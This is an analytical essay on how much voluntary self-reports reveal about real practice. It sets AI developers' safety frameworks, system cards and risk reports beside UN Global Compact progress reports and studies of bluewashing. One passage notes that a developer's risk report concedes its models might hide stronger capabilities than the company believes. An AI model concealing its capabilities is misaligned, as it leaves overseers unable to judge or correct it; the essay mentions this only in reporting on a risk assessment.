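# What voluntary progress reports from frontier AI developers can and cannot reveal about safety practice

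## What a company's own report can tell an outsider

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of them publish accounts of how they manage the risks of those models. The developers' own staff write most of these accounts, and people with independent access to the evidence have checked only a few. When a developer publishes such an account, what should an outside reader believe about its safety work that they had no reason to believe before?

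A voluntary progress report is a company's own periodic account of how it is keeping a promise that no law required it to make. Companies in other industries have published such reports for two decades. Thousands have filed them with the UN Global Compact, a UN programme on responsible business, and researchers have studied both the reports and the conduct they describe. AI has no record of comparable length, so the older one is the obvious place to look for base rates.

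### What AI developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards those capabilities require. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. They differ on important points, such as how often the developer tests, where it sets its thresholds, and whether its planned responses include deleting a model or only pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published one.

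A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, is closer to a progress report than a framework is, since a framework is mostly a promise about future conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 includes bad results as well as good ones. In one set of tests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks of the models compared, but also the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

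In a risk report, a developer assesses, with supporting arguments, how much danger its models pose at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long case that catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) is unlikely. The case has eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. A critic can challenge such an argument one step at a time, which is harder with a paragraph of assurances. Some developers also answer a standard questionnaire that they did not choose the questions for, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs for the G7 governments.

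By late 2026, the word "voluntary" needs qualifying, because developers' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). California passed its law in 2025, and Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how the state applies it to matter well beyond its borders. Outside checks are growing too. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's own governance, request external review of risk reports. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Hiring an auditor doesn't mean an audit has taken place, however, and most of the documents developers have already published predate any such arrangement.

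### The Global Compact and its annual report

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Global Compact to business leaders at Davos on 31 January 1999, and the programme began in 2000. Member companies pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, anti-corruption. Papa Louis Fall and Mohamed Mounir Zahran, inspectors who reviewed the programme for the UN, stress in *United Nations corporate partnerships* (2010) that its founders meant it as a tool for learning. The Compact does not police companies, measure their behaviour or enforce the principles. Critics had by then coined the word "bluewashing", after the UN's blue flag, for companies' use of their UN association to improve their image without doing anything new.

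Each member of the UN Global Compact must file an annual Communication on Progress (COP). The 2024 COP required a statement of support signed by the chief executive, plus either a questionnaire or a sustainability report, according to the UN Global Compact's *The Communication on Progress*. A company that misses the deadline is publicly labelled "non-communicating" and faces removal from the list of participants if it still does not file. The UN Global Compact publishes companies' submissions but disclaims responsibility for their accuracy.

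Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), in *Using the Threat of Scrutiny*, describe commit-and-report programmes, which a company can join just by making a public pledge and which later require it to report on its progress. The organisers publish the members' names and hope that customers, activists and journalists will check on them. An obvious weakness is that free riders can join for the reputation with no intention of doing the work. AI developers' reporting is similar in its essentials, since developers make a public promise and then give their own account of keeping it. However, for most of the history of this reporting, no organiser kept a list of members or set a deadline.

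### Filing, coverage, truth and practice

People tend to confuse four questions about a report: whether the company filed it, what it covers, whether it is true, and whether the company's practice matches it.

Anyone with access to the register can check whether a company filed a report. Checking whether the report covers everything it should is harder, because the reader has to know what belongs there to notice what is missing. The danger is selective disclosure, which means reporting favourable facts while leaving out equally relevant unfavourable ones. For example, a developer that ran ten tests could, without stating anything false, publish only the six its model passed.

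Most outsiders can't tell from a company's report whether its claims are true. They need outside verification, a check by someone who did not write the claims and can see evidence beyond the published text. Even then, it is hard to verify boilerplate, which is text so general that a company with good practice and one with poor practice could both publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, opens with a promise to outline "comprehensive safety measures" for the model. An outsider could in principle check the measures themselves, such as running the coding agent in a sandbox. But any developer could call any set of measures "comprehensive", and it is hard to imagine an inspection that would refute it.

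A company's report can be true and still mislead readers about what the company does. Suppose a developer reports that its rules require a certain test before every release, but staff skip the test to meet a deadline. The report is still accurate about the rules, but a reader who took it as a description of practice would be wrong. This gap between a company's stated policy and its actions is called decoupling. Kayser and colleagues draw on earlier research for the same contrast between sincere commitments, which can change a company's decisions and daily tasks, and symbolic ones, which tend to change neither.

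Fall and Zahran concluded that the Global Compact's COP does not adequately verify whether companies implement the principles. A filed COP therefore shows an outsider that the company reported and, once read, which topics the report covers. The outsider needs evidence from elsewhere to judge whether the report is true and whether the company follows the principles in practice.

### When a report counts as evidence

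A report is evidence of good practice only if companies with poor practice would be less likely to publish it. If both kinds of company would be equally likely to publish the same document, as with pure boilerplate, reading it should change nobody's mind, however long and sincere it is. Milgrom (1981) formalizes this idea in *Good News and Bad News*, where a signal is good news about quality if its probability rises with quality, and neutral if its probability is the same at every level of quality.

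How much a report should move a reader then depends on the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{poor} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{poor})}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much a report or a verified claim can tell an outsider. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have good safety practice and 700 have poor practice, so a reader who knows nothing else about a company gives it a 30% chance of being good. Suppose 90% of the good companies and 60% of the poor ones file a report. Suppose also that 80% of the good companies, but only 10% of the poor ones, could make a specific claim that an outsider has verified.

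| What the reader learns about a company | Good companies that fit | Poor companies that fit | Chance that practice is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| It filed a report | 270 | 420 | about 39% |
| It filed nothing | 30 | 280 | about 10% |
| It made the verified claim | 240 | 70 | about 77% |

Filing a report raises the chance that a company is a good one only from 30% to 39%. Most of the companies that filed are still poor ones, because there were more poor companies to begin with and most of them filed too. Not filing has a larger effect, lowering the chance to about 10%, because filing is common and good companies rarely fail to do it. If poor companies also filed at 90%, the chance would stay at 30% whether or not a company filed.

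The verified claim is much stronger evidence of good practice, almost entirely because so few poor companies make it. If the claim were not verified, and 70% of poor companies printed the same sentence because nobody would check, it would fit 240 good companies and 490 poor ones. The chance that a company making the claim had good practice would then be about 33%, which is lower than the chance based on filing alone under the original numbers.

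The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who, before the company filed, thought there was a 60% chance it was a good one should end at about 69%, while a reader who began at 30% should end at about 39%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, but they still disagree about whether the company is probably good.

Companies with poor practices may be less likely to file reports. The pledge itself does not distinguish them, since, as Kayser and colleagues point out, free riders can make it as easily as committed companies. A report takes more work, especially for a company that has never written one, and a public list of members invites people to look for hypocrites. Their data on the Global Compact fit this account. Companies with reporting experience were more likely to join, and companies with a history of misleading disclosure were less likely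 to. The deterrent was stronger for misleading companies that had previously been less visible to the public, and for those based in countries with strong norms of corporate transparency. This is evidence that companies with good and poor practices can differ in how likely they are to file. But the study examined whether joining indicates that a company is open, and a company can be open about mediocre practice.

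### Should silence count as bad news?

In the example, 40% of poor companies stay silent, but a well-known argument in economics implies that, under the right conditions, almost no company should. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the seller's words, every seller with any apples does best to state the full number. Economists call this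 unravelling.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom also notes a second, degenerate outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman issues only empty ones. This outcome describes boilerplate and its readers well, but Milgrom sets it aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore a precise report.

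If the argument held for AI safety, outsiders could do without disclosure laws and assume the worst of any developer that left something out. But it depends on strong assumptions, including that statements are true and easy to check. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can verify because nobody has specified what "best" means. Much writing about AI safety has the same problem. Milgrom's version also requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he concedes is an extreme assumption.

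A detailed account of safeguards may also help competitors or attackers, and it takes staff time to write. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the objection that disclosure is costly to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s, and its version of the model is easy to illustrate with the apples. Suppose every quantity from zero to 100 is equally likely and that disclosing costs the seller the value of ten apples. A seller discloses only if the number of apples, less ten, is at least what buyers would pay for an unlabelled box. In equilibrium, sellers with fewer than about 20 apples stay silent, and buyers value an unlabelled box at about ten. Silence still suggests a low number, but it no longer means an empty box, and buyers can't tell a seller with 19 apples from one with none.

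Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. Later researchers took from him the explanation that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose that, in the apple example, disclosure has no cost, but one seller in five does not know what is in the box and cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is hiding a low count. Nearly a third of the informed sellers, those with fewer than about 31 apples, can now stay silent and pass as uninformed, and a silent box sells for about 31.

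This objection seems to me the more serious one for AI, because a developer partly chooses what it knows. If a developer publishes no result for a dangerous-capability test, the result may have been bad, or the developer may never have run the test. Readers cannot tell which from the report. Neither possibility is reassuring, but they call for different remedies.

Disclosure costs and ignorance do not always keep companies silent. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so damning that companies disclose despite the cost. They also fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that a substantial share contained bad news, which a model with the same fixed cost for every company would rule out. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary greatly between companies. Silence can therefore mean different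 things from different developers, and an outsider usually does not know which developer had the stronger reason for it.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts that a salesman holds, so the salesman deliberately reports only the most favourable ones. A rational buyer is not fooled, and assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Many readers of a system card that runs to hundreds of pages are in that buyer's position, since they will read the summary and little else.

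Readers can be too trusting about what a report leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders held private information and receivers had to guess it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they predicted the receivers' guesses accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of a developer's safety report seldom get such feedback, because the facts the developer left out mostly stay inside the company.

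## What Global Compact reports contain and leave out

Readers can check a COP against the Global Compact's rules to see what it may be missing. The Compact introduced the reporting requirement in 2003, according to Hamid and Johner's *The United Nations Global Compact Communication on Progress policy* (2012), and has changed the required contents several times since.

### From free-form report to online questionnaire

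According to the UN Global Compact's *GC 2008 Annual Review*, a COP at first had only to state the company's continued support for the Compact, describe practical actions the company had taken, and measure the outcomes, using standard indicators "as much as possible". The company could choose any format. Fall and Zahran note that the Compact's office looked at 1,230 COPs from 2006 to 2009 and found that 53% were separate documents, while 42% were part of a company's ordinary publications, such as its annual report.

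Companies used this freedom very differently. Malan (2008), in *Global Compact*, looked briefly at the latest COPs of 16 African companies. A beach resort filed a photocopy of a newspaper article about one of its social projects. FirstRand, a South African bank, printed the ten principles inside the back cover of its sustainability report. Tata Zambia fitted its answers into a one-page table, where the entry on corruption read "We have a disciplinary code". Coca-Cola's bottler in Ghana described what its code contained and added local audit findings and reports of fraud. It also stated that the environmental regulator checked its discharges every month and had issued no summonses since the company installed wastewater treatment plants, a claim an outsider could check with the regulator.

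Malan does not dismiss the badly presented reports. FirstRand's report and the newspaper article both described relevant practices, though neither company connected them to the principles. A poor COP could therefore come from a company that had done something worth reporting but put little effort into the report.

The Compact gave the title "Notable" to outstanding COPs. According to *The Practical Guide to the United Nations Global Compact Communication on Progress* (2009), a Notable COP showed performance over several years so that readers could judge progress, explained which issues mattered most, and included a plan for the following year. A company could remain a member without meeting these criteria.

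The Compact tightened its minimum reporting requirements in 2009. Companies that had been members for five years had to report actions in all four areas covered by its ten principles, or explain why an area was not relevant to their business. New members had to file within one year of joining instead of two. 3BL Media's *Global Compact agrees further rule-tightening* adds that the Compact expected companies to state whether they had a human rights policy, describe their environmental management systems and give the outcomes of their anti-corruption work. Companies also had to state whether a third party had verified the information, but they could comply by answering "no".

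The UN Global Compact then introduced grades in February 2011, as its *Global Compact Officially Launches Differentiation Programme* (2011) announced. A company whose COP met the minimum requirements became "GC Active", and one that believed its COP described more advanced practice could declare itself "GC Advanced". Companies below the minimum had twelve months to meet it and had access to a learning programme. The grades concerned what a company disclosed, and the Compact stated openly that they rested on self-assessment.

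The Compact has since moved to a standard online questionnaire, with public data beginning in 2023. It does not score or rank the answers, according to its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire*. It also dropped the Active and Advanced levels, at least until it understands the new data better, as it explains in *Are there any differentiation "Levels" within the CoP?* The chief executive's statement is now a standard template that the executive signs electronically. Companies can still upload a sustainability report instead of answering the questions, although the Compact's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide* describes the questionnaire as "strongly preferred".

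### Which topics companies covered

The best early evidence on what the reports contain comes from a Fondation Guilé study of 40 companies' COPs, which the UN Global Compact summarised in its 2008 review. The study covered four industries, with the companies in each split evenly between developed and emerging economies. All were large, and the Compact considered them relatively advanced reporters, so the sample probably makes reporting across the whole membership look better than it was.

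Their reports scored 55% for comprehensiveness on environmental responsibility and 47% on human rights. They scored much lower on freedom of association (23%), child labour (21%) and forced labour (19%). Fall and Zahran found much the same pattern in a random sample of 58 COPs from companies of different sizes, where environmental topics again ranked highest and the same three labour topics ranked lowest.

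Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, but so could differences in which topics are relevant to each company. A company can write about recycling without embarrassment, while an honest account of forced labour among its suppliers might include something it would rather not publish. However, a consultancy with 300 office workers may just have little to report about child labour. To prove selective disclosure, a researcher would need to know what a company chose to omit. Both studies used the published reports, so they could show only where coverage was thin.

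The 2009 rule on explaining gaps might have helped readers distinguish innocent omissions from others, but it applied to the four broad areas and not to each of the ten principles. A company could seemingly satisfy the rule for labour by describing its work against discrimination, without mentioning forced labour or explaining the omission.

### Policies without results

The Guilé study also found that companies wrote more about their commitments and management systems than about their performance and achievements. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall reporting scored between 0.3 and 0.5 for comprehensiveness and between 0.4 and 0.6 for quality. The Compact saw the same weakness in reporting on corruption. Few companies covered the subject comprehensively, and most that reported on it mentioned a policy but explained poorly how they applied it.

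This matters because a company can write a policy once and cite it every year. Results are more informative, but the company has to measure them first, and many members apparently had not. More than a third of participating companies had set no measurable sustainability targets, 55% were monitoring their progress, and only 29% had studied whether their policies had any effect outside the company, according to a progress report covered in Colby's Bloomberg article, *Companies Failing to Live Up to UN Sustainable Development Vows*. Colby gives no sample size, and the figures describe what companies did rather than what they wrote in their COPs.

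If the figures are roughly right, though, companies often left outcomes out of their reports because they had never studied their effects on the outside world, not because they were hiding findings. A rule requiring companies to publish their findings would therefore have produced few, because most companies would have had to do the studies first. Some companies also told the Compact that they had no standard method for measuring progress towards the UN's goals.

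In the Compact's survey for its 2008 review, 38% of responding companies said the COP benefited them by demonstrating active participation in the Compact, the most common choice. Only 25% said it contributed to continuous improvement in performance. For many members, then, the main benefit of filing a COP seems to have been showing that they took part.

### Who read the reports before publication

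Two thirds of the 58 COPs that Fall and Zahran examined met all the requirements in the Compact's guide. This figure measures what the reports covered, not whether they were true.

The inspectors also compared their own assessments with the labels on the Compact's website. Some COPs labelled as meeting all requirements were unsatisfactory, and some labelled as falling short were adequate. The inspectors do not say how many labels were wrong, so readers cannot work out the error rate. Busy outsiders look at these labels first, but the labels were unreliable even about whether a COP had the required contents.

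The Compact's office told the inspectors that it lacked the capacity to check the information in COPs. Companies could submit them in any language, which made checking harder. The board had discussed independent validation or certification but had not agreed on it.

The inspectors had designed surveys for the Compact's business and non-business participants, but the office declined to provide contact details, citing confidentiality and "client survey fatigue". The refusal may have been in good faith, since companies do tire of surveys. The office instead offered the results of its own recent survey of business participants. Fall and Zahran concluded that they had been unable to get independent views from participants on the initiative's success. The UN's own inspectors therefore had to rely partly on the Compact's account of itself, much as readers of a COP rely on the company's.

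A survey of the Compact's 90 local networks, which are groups of participants in particular countries or regions, had a 43% response rate. Of the networks that responded, about a third gave companies feedback after they submitted a COP, and a quarter organised peer reviews, in which companies comment on each other's reports. The Spanish network reviewed COPs for clarity, completeness and compliance before they went online. This kind of review can catch a missing topic or a vague sentence, but it is not outside verification.

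### How outside readers graded the self-declared leaders

For *Communicating progress on meeting the United Nations Global Compact goals*, Malan and Ungerer (2018) read the COPs of all 19 South African companies then active in the Compact, along with each chief executive's statement and any linked outside documents the company relied on. They then placed each COP on a four-point scale.

| Overall assessment | Companies | Share |
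|---|---|---|
| Mainly public relations | 4 | 21% |
| Mainly compliance with the Compact's rules | 14 | 74% |
| Clear commitment to the Compact | 0 | 0% |
| Clear commitment, and an example of best practice | 1 | 5% |

Four of the 19 companies had declared themselves Advanced, the Compact's highest grade: Unilever, Sasol, Mondi and the electricity utility Eskom. Only Eskom reached the upper half of the scale. Malan and Ungerer considered the other three companies' reports mainly compliance or mainly public relations. Three doubtful cases out of four is a poor result, but four companies are too few to estimate how often the Advanced label was undeserved across the Compact.

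The scale mixes a company's apparent motive with the quality of its report, though a company might write a COP purely to satisfy the rules and still fill it with useful figures. Malan and Ungerer admit that they found it difficult to measure the quality of some statements. They also found that 18 of the 19 companies justified corporate responsibility mainly by its benefits to the business, not on moral grounds. This finding is relevant to business ethics but is weak evidence of how much the companies disclosed.

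Eskom is an awkward best example. In its 2012 COP, the chief executive expressed confidence that the company was "becoming financially sustainable". Barely a year later, Eskom had to accept a government bailout of 250 billion rand, and the strained electricity grid led to frequent rolling blackouts. South Africa's Public Protector, an official watchdog, later implicated the company in a report on state capture, roughly private interests gaining control of public institutions. Malan and Ungerer wrote, in a note to the summary of their study in the University of Stellenbosch Business School's *South Africa and the UN Global Compact*, that the situation at Eskom had been "far worse" than they knew at the time, and recommended healthy scepticism towards public reports. They had graded only the report, and had said explicitly that they were not judging whether Eskom deserved its position. The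 financial forecast was also outside the ten principles, though these do cover corruption.

### Did the reports get worse?

Showing that COPs declined in quality would require scoring reports from the same companies in different years by the same criteria. No such study seems to exist, and the existing studies are hard to compare. The Fondation Guilé scored how comprehensive the reports of 40 large companies worldwide were, Fall and Zahran checked 58 companies of all sizes against the Compact's guide, and Malan and Ungerer judged how committed 19 South African companies appeared. A lower score in a later study could be due entirely to the different criteria.

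The nearest thing to a comparison over time comes from South Africa, where six companies appear in both Malan's 2008 notes and the later study. Malan and Ungerer give the overall grade for only one of them, Eskom. In 2008, Malan described Eskom's COP as six pages long, with some relevant references and some signs of copying and pasting from other documents. Its 2012 report received the top mark. Eskom's reporting therefore improved while the company's actual condition was getting worse.

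Changes in membership make averages especially misleading. Companies submitted 167 COPs in 2004, 1,732 in 2008 and 11,529 in 2025. In an invented example, 100 long-standing members write reports that average 6 out of 10. Over the next few years they improve to 7, while 300 inexperienced companies join and write reports that score 3. The overall average falls from 6 to 4, although no company's reports have got worse. The Global Compact also removes members that do not report, which can raise the average without any company improving if the weakest reporters stop filing.

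The move to a questionnaire creates another false impression of decline. A company that used to submit 26 pages about its own operations, as the bank BGFI did in Malan's sample, might now submit only ticked boxes. Its COP is less detailed, but the company may be publishing the same detail in its sustainability report. Other companies would report more than before, such as the beach resort that filed a newspaper cutting, if they answered every question.

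The effect on the public record therefore depends on what else a company publishes. The COP is the only sustainability reporting that 42% of small and medium-sized participants in Switzerland and Liechtenstein do, according to the UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. If such a company once wrote a detailed COP and now only ticks boxes, outsiders have lost that detail altogether. Nobody appears to have counted how many companies have done this.

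The evidence for a general decline in the reports is weak. If anything, it points towards broader coverage of the principles. Several of the African companies in Malan's notes had barely linked their reports to the principles, whereas every COP in Fall and Zahran's sample covered at least nine of them. The samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The Compact was already complaining in 2008 that companies wrote too little about results, and there is no good evidence that they wrote more before then.

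### What a tick box gains and loses

The main argument for the questionnaire is that free-form reports are almost impossible to compare. A reader who wanted to know how many members linked executive pay to sustainability would have had to search thousands of documents in many languages, most of which would not have mentioned the subject. The questionnaire makes omissions easier to notice, because every company gets the same questions, set by someone else, and readers can see which ones it did not answer.

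The answers can reveal unflattering facts that few companies would volunteer in a report they designed themselves. Most of the 178 participants from Switzerland and Liechtenstein that filed in 2025 had codes of conduct and processes for checking risks in their business, but only a small minority had linked executive pay to sustainability performance. Only one in five took part in collective action against corruption, such as work with other companies in the same industry. Many had environmental policies but no concrete plan for adapting to climate change.

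Companies can also compare their own answers with those of all respondents, or of companies in the same region, country or sector, according to the UN Global Compact's *2025 CoP Data Visualization Tool Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A manager who learns that most competitors already train their suppliers on corruption can use that to argue for similar training before the board. The public can compare aggregate answers from 2023 to 2025, according to the UN Global Compact's *CoP Aggregated Data*. This gives researchers a more consistent measure than they had for the older reports, although changes in who responds can still distort the trend.

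The tool's summary pages show a "% of total respondents taking 'Positive Action'" on each topic, but the Compact leaves out answers it classifies as "other" when it calculates this figure. It divides the number of positive answers by the total number of positive and negative answers. If 100 companies responded to a question, with 45 giving a positive answer, 15 a negative one and 40 an "other" one, the tool would show 75% (45 out of 60), even though only 45% of respondents gave a positive answer. Users can find out which answers count as positive by hovering over a data point, but someone who copies the headline figure into a presentation probably won't.

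The data also leave out member companies that uploaded a sustainability report and skipped the questionnaire. In Switzerland and Liechtenstein, these made up about 37.5% of submissions, or roughly 67 companies. It seems plausible that they tend to have the most developed reporting. If so, a company that benchmarks itself against the rest is comparing itself with a weaker group than it realises. The Compact also keeps extreme values in the numerical data. It shows some questions only to companies that gave certain earlier answers, so the number of respondents varies by question. Users cannot yet download the data as a spreadsheet file, so an independent researcher who wanted to redo the calculations would have to collect answers from individual company pages.

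The two companies in Malan's notes that had codes of conduct show the loss of detail most clearly. If a questionnaire asks whether a company has an anti-corruption code, Tata Zambia and the Coca-Cola bottler in Ghana can both truthfully tick "yes". They would look identical on that question, even though their free-form reports showed that one had written a single sentence and the other had published audit findings. Some of the Compact's questions call for numbers or free text, which can restore part of the difference, but those answers are harder to compare, and comparison was the reason for having a questionnaire.

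In its 2026 revision, the Compact dealt with this trade-off by removing seven quantitative questions from the environment section, and others on corruption, because the data had been difficult to interpret or compare, according to the consultancy Nexio Projects (2026). The new version puts more weight on questions about management systems. The Compact's Italian network, in *An evolving regulatory and international context*, presents the revision as a gain for transparency and the quality of information, and dropping such data may well be an improvement. But the Guilé study had criticised companies in 2008 for writing more about their systems than their performance, and the standard form now encourages them to do so even more.

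## Whether companies that report behave better

*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested whether Global Compact members behave better than other companies, using outside analysts' ratings of 2,950 publicly traded US firms from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 of the firms were members. After joining, members added policies and programmes, but their pollution, labour controversies and similar problems also grew relative to other firms.

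The study compares members with non-members, so its results are about joining a commit-and-report programme and cannot isolate the effect of writing a report. Non-members may publish sustainability reports of their own, and until 2009 a new member could go four years without filing a COP before the Compact removed it. Four of the 42 members eventually lost their membership for not filing.

### Cheap and costly improvements

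The ratings came from the KLD database, whose analysts gave each firm a yes or no on a list of indicators every year. Berliner and Prakash used nine "strengths" and eleven "concerns" covering the environment and human rights, including labour rights. The strengths include recycling, pollution prevention and human rights policies, while the concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major recent controversies over labour standards in the supply chain.

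Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as easy to acquire, because a firm could earn one for a programme that did not work. The "clean energy" strength even covered acknowledging that climate change affected the firm's operations. Concerns are harder to remove, since the firm may have to change how it makes its products or deal with abuses at distant suppliers. Earlier research by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, which they cite, supports this division for the environmental ratings. It found that concerns matched firms' past and future pollution and their record of obeying regulations, while strengths did not. The division is less clear for labour, where a firm could also earn a strength for particularly good union relations abroad, which are probably hard to achieve.

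An AI developer gives up much less by publishing a safety framework than by holding back a profitable model because its safeguards are inadequate.

### Changes after joining

Firms that joined the Compact had more strengths and more concerns than other firms even before joining, so comparing the two groups in a single year would mix the effect of joining with those earlier differences. Berliner and Prakash instead compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences.

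Suppose, with invented numbers, that members averaged 2 concerns before joining and 3 afterwards, while other firms went from 0.4 to 0.6 over the same years. The estimated effect of joining is the members' increase minus the other firms' increase, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 concerns. Subtracting in this way removes permanent differences between firms and any trend that added the same amount to every firm's rating. Berliner and Prakash also controlled for size and profits, and counted a firm as a member only from the year after it joined, so that they would not attribute its earlier conduct to membership.

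In the main analysis, membership raised strengths by 1.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely firms' ratings vary) and concerns by 0.71. One standard deviation was less than one indicator, because about 90% of the ratings showed no strengths and 83% showed no concerns. Members gained only about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to other firms. The increase in concerns was larger for human rights (1.02 standard deviations) than for the environment (0.46).

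Berliner and Prakash conclude that members of the UN Global Compact were shirking strategically. On their account, firms took the inexpensive steps and benefited from their association with the UN, but did not address the expensive problems.

### How well the result holds up

The study includes fourteen versions of the analysis, and concerns rose in every one. The size of the increase varies a great deal, however.

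| Version of the analysis | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, in standard deviations | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Main analysis, in number of indicators | +1.13 | +0.53 |
| Similar firms in the same sector, in standard deviations | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instrumental variables, in standard deviations | +5.08 | +3.53 |
| Proportional change | about +15%, not statistically significant | about +18%, significant only at the 10% level |

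The concerns of firms that joined might have risen anyway. For example, a mining company that expects protests over a new site might join the Compact in advance, and its concerns would then rise whether or not it had joined. To reduce this problem, Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profitability, and in one version from the same sector. This cut the increase in concerns by about half. But they did not match firms on earlier ratings, so members may still have started with more concerns than their matches.

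Berliner and Prakash also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that pushes firms to join but affects their conduct in no other way. Their instrument was the number or share of other firms in the same sector that had joined by the previous year, in the US and in seven other countries, because firms tend to copy their peers. They see no other plausible way for peers' membership to affect a firm's conduct, but a campaign against an entire industry could both push its firms into the Compact and bring more of their controversies to light. The estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that joining a programme that requires very little leads to roughly two and a half extra concerns per firm.

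The proportional version gives the most reason for caution. In the invented example, members' concerns rose from 2 to 3 and other firms' from 0.4 to 0.6, so both groups' concerns grew by half. The main method would still find an effect of 0.8, because members started from a higher level. When Berliner and Prakash compared proportional changes, members' concerns rose by about 18% relative to other firms, with a 95% confidence interval running from roughly zero to 41%. The evidence that joining made concerns worse is much weaker here than in the main analysis. The gain in strengths was also no longer statistically significant, so Berliner and Prakash read this version as even worse for the Compact.

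Joining might also attract scrutiny from activists, which could add to the concerns recorded against a company even if its conduct hasn't changed. Berliner and Prakash accounted for this with a model that separates firms with a clean record from firms that nobody had examined properly. Members were more likely than non-members to have had their strengths examined, but there was no clear difference in whether their concerns had been examined. Members still had more concerns after the adjustment.

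This helps only partly, because the model could account for differences between sectors but not between individual firms. It also captures only whether a firm received enough scrutiny to be rated, so it would miss the increase if a large company that analysts already follow attracted twice as many investigators after joining.

The study also covers only 42 member firms. An average increase of half a concern per firm comes to about 22 extra concerns in total, so a few bad years at a handful of companies could account for much of it. All the firms were large, publicly traded American companies, and Berliner and Prakash warn against extending the result to smaller members or those in other countries. The study is good evidence that joining did not greatly reduce harm at firms like these, but much weaker evidence that joining increased it.

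### What the favourable studies measured

Several other studies found that members did better than non-members, but mostly on measures that take companies less effort to meet. Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to Berliner and Prakash, the study found that members were more likely to have human rights policies and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. In *Encouraging greater compliance*, Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz (2013) tested whether membership improved companies' behaviour or was just a public relations stunt by checking which of the 20 largest automotive and utility companies filed sustainability reports using the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative. Members did so more often.

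A human rights policy is close to what KLD counts as a strength. Using a recognised reporting standard may make a company's reports easier to compare, but it is weak evidence of what happens in its factories. Neither study addressed the possibility that companies that already had more policies and better reporting were more likely to join. Members do not always do better, even on measures that take less effort to meet. Hamann and colleagues (2009) looked at how the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange checked for human rights risks and found no effect of membership.

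Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, argues that researchers had been judging companies by measures that were either too easy or too hard to meet. Almost any member of such an initiative can write a policy, while even a committed company may struggle to improve conditions at thousands of suppliers within a few years. Thrall therefore measured whether companies publicly answered allegations of misconduct. The data came from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO that forwards complaints from unions, local groups and other NGOs to the companies involved and publishes any reply.

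Thrall examined 1,515 cases between 2004 and 2018 in which the centre approached one of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Members answered about 88% of the time and non-members about 67%. After controlling for year, permanent differences between companies and several other factors, Thrall estimated the gap at 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 24.0).

Members might have faced easier complaints, so Thrall also looked at 81 complaints that each named at least four companies. Members' response rate was still more than 20 percentage points higher than that of non-members accused in the same complaint. This comparison makes the difference in responsiveness fairly convincing, but Thrall does not claim to have shown that membership caused it.

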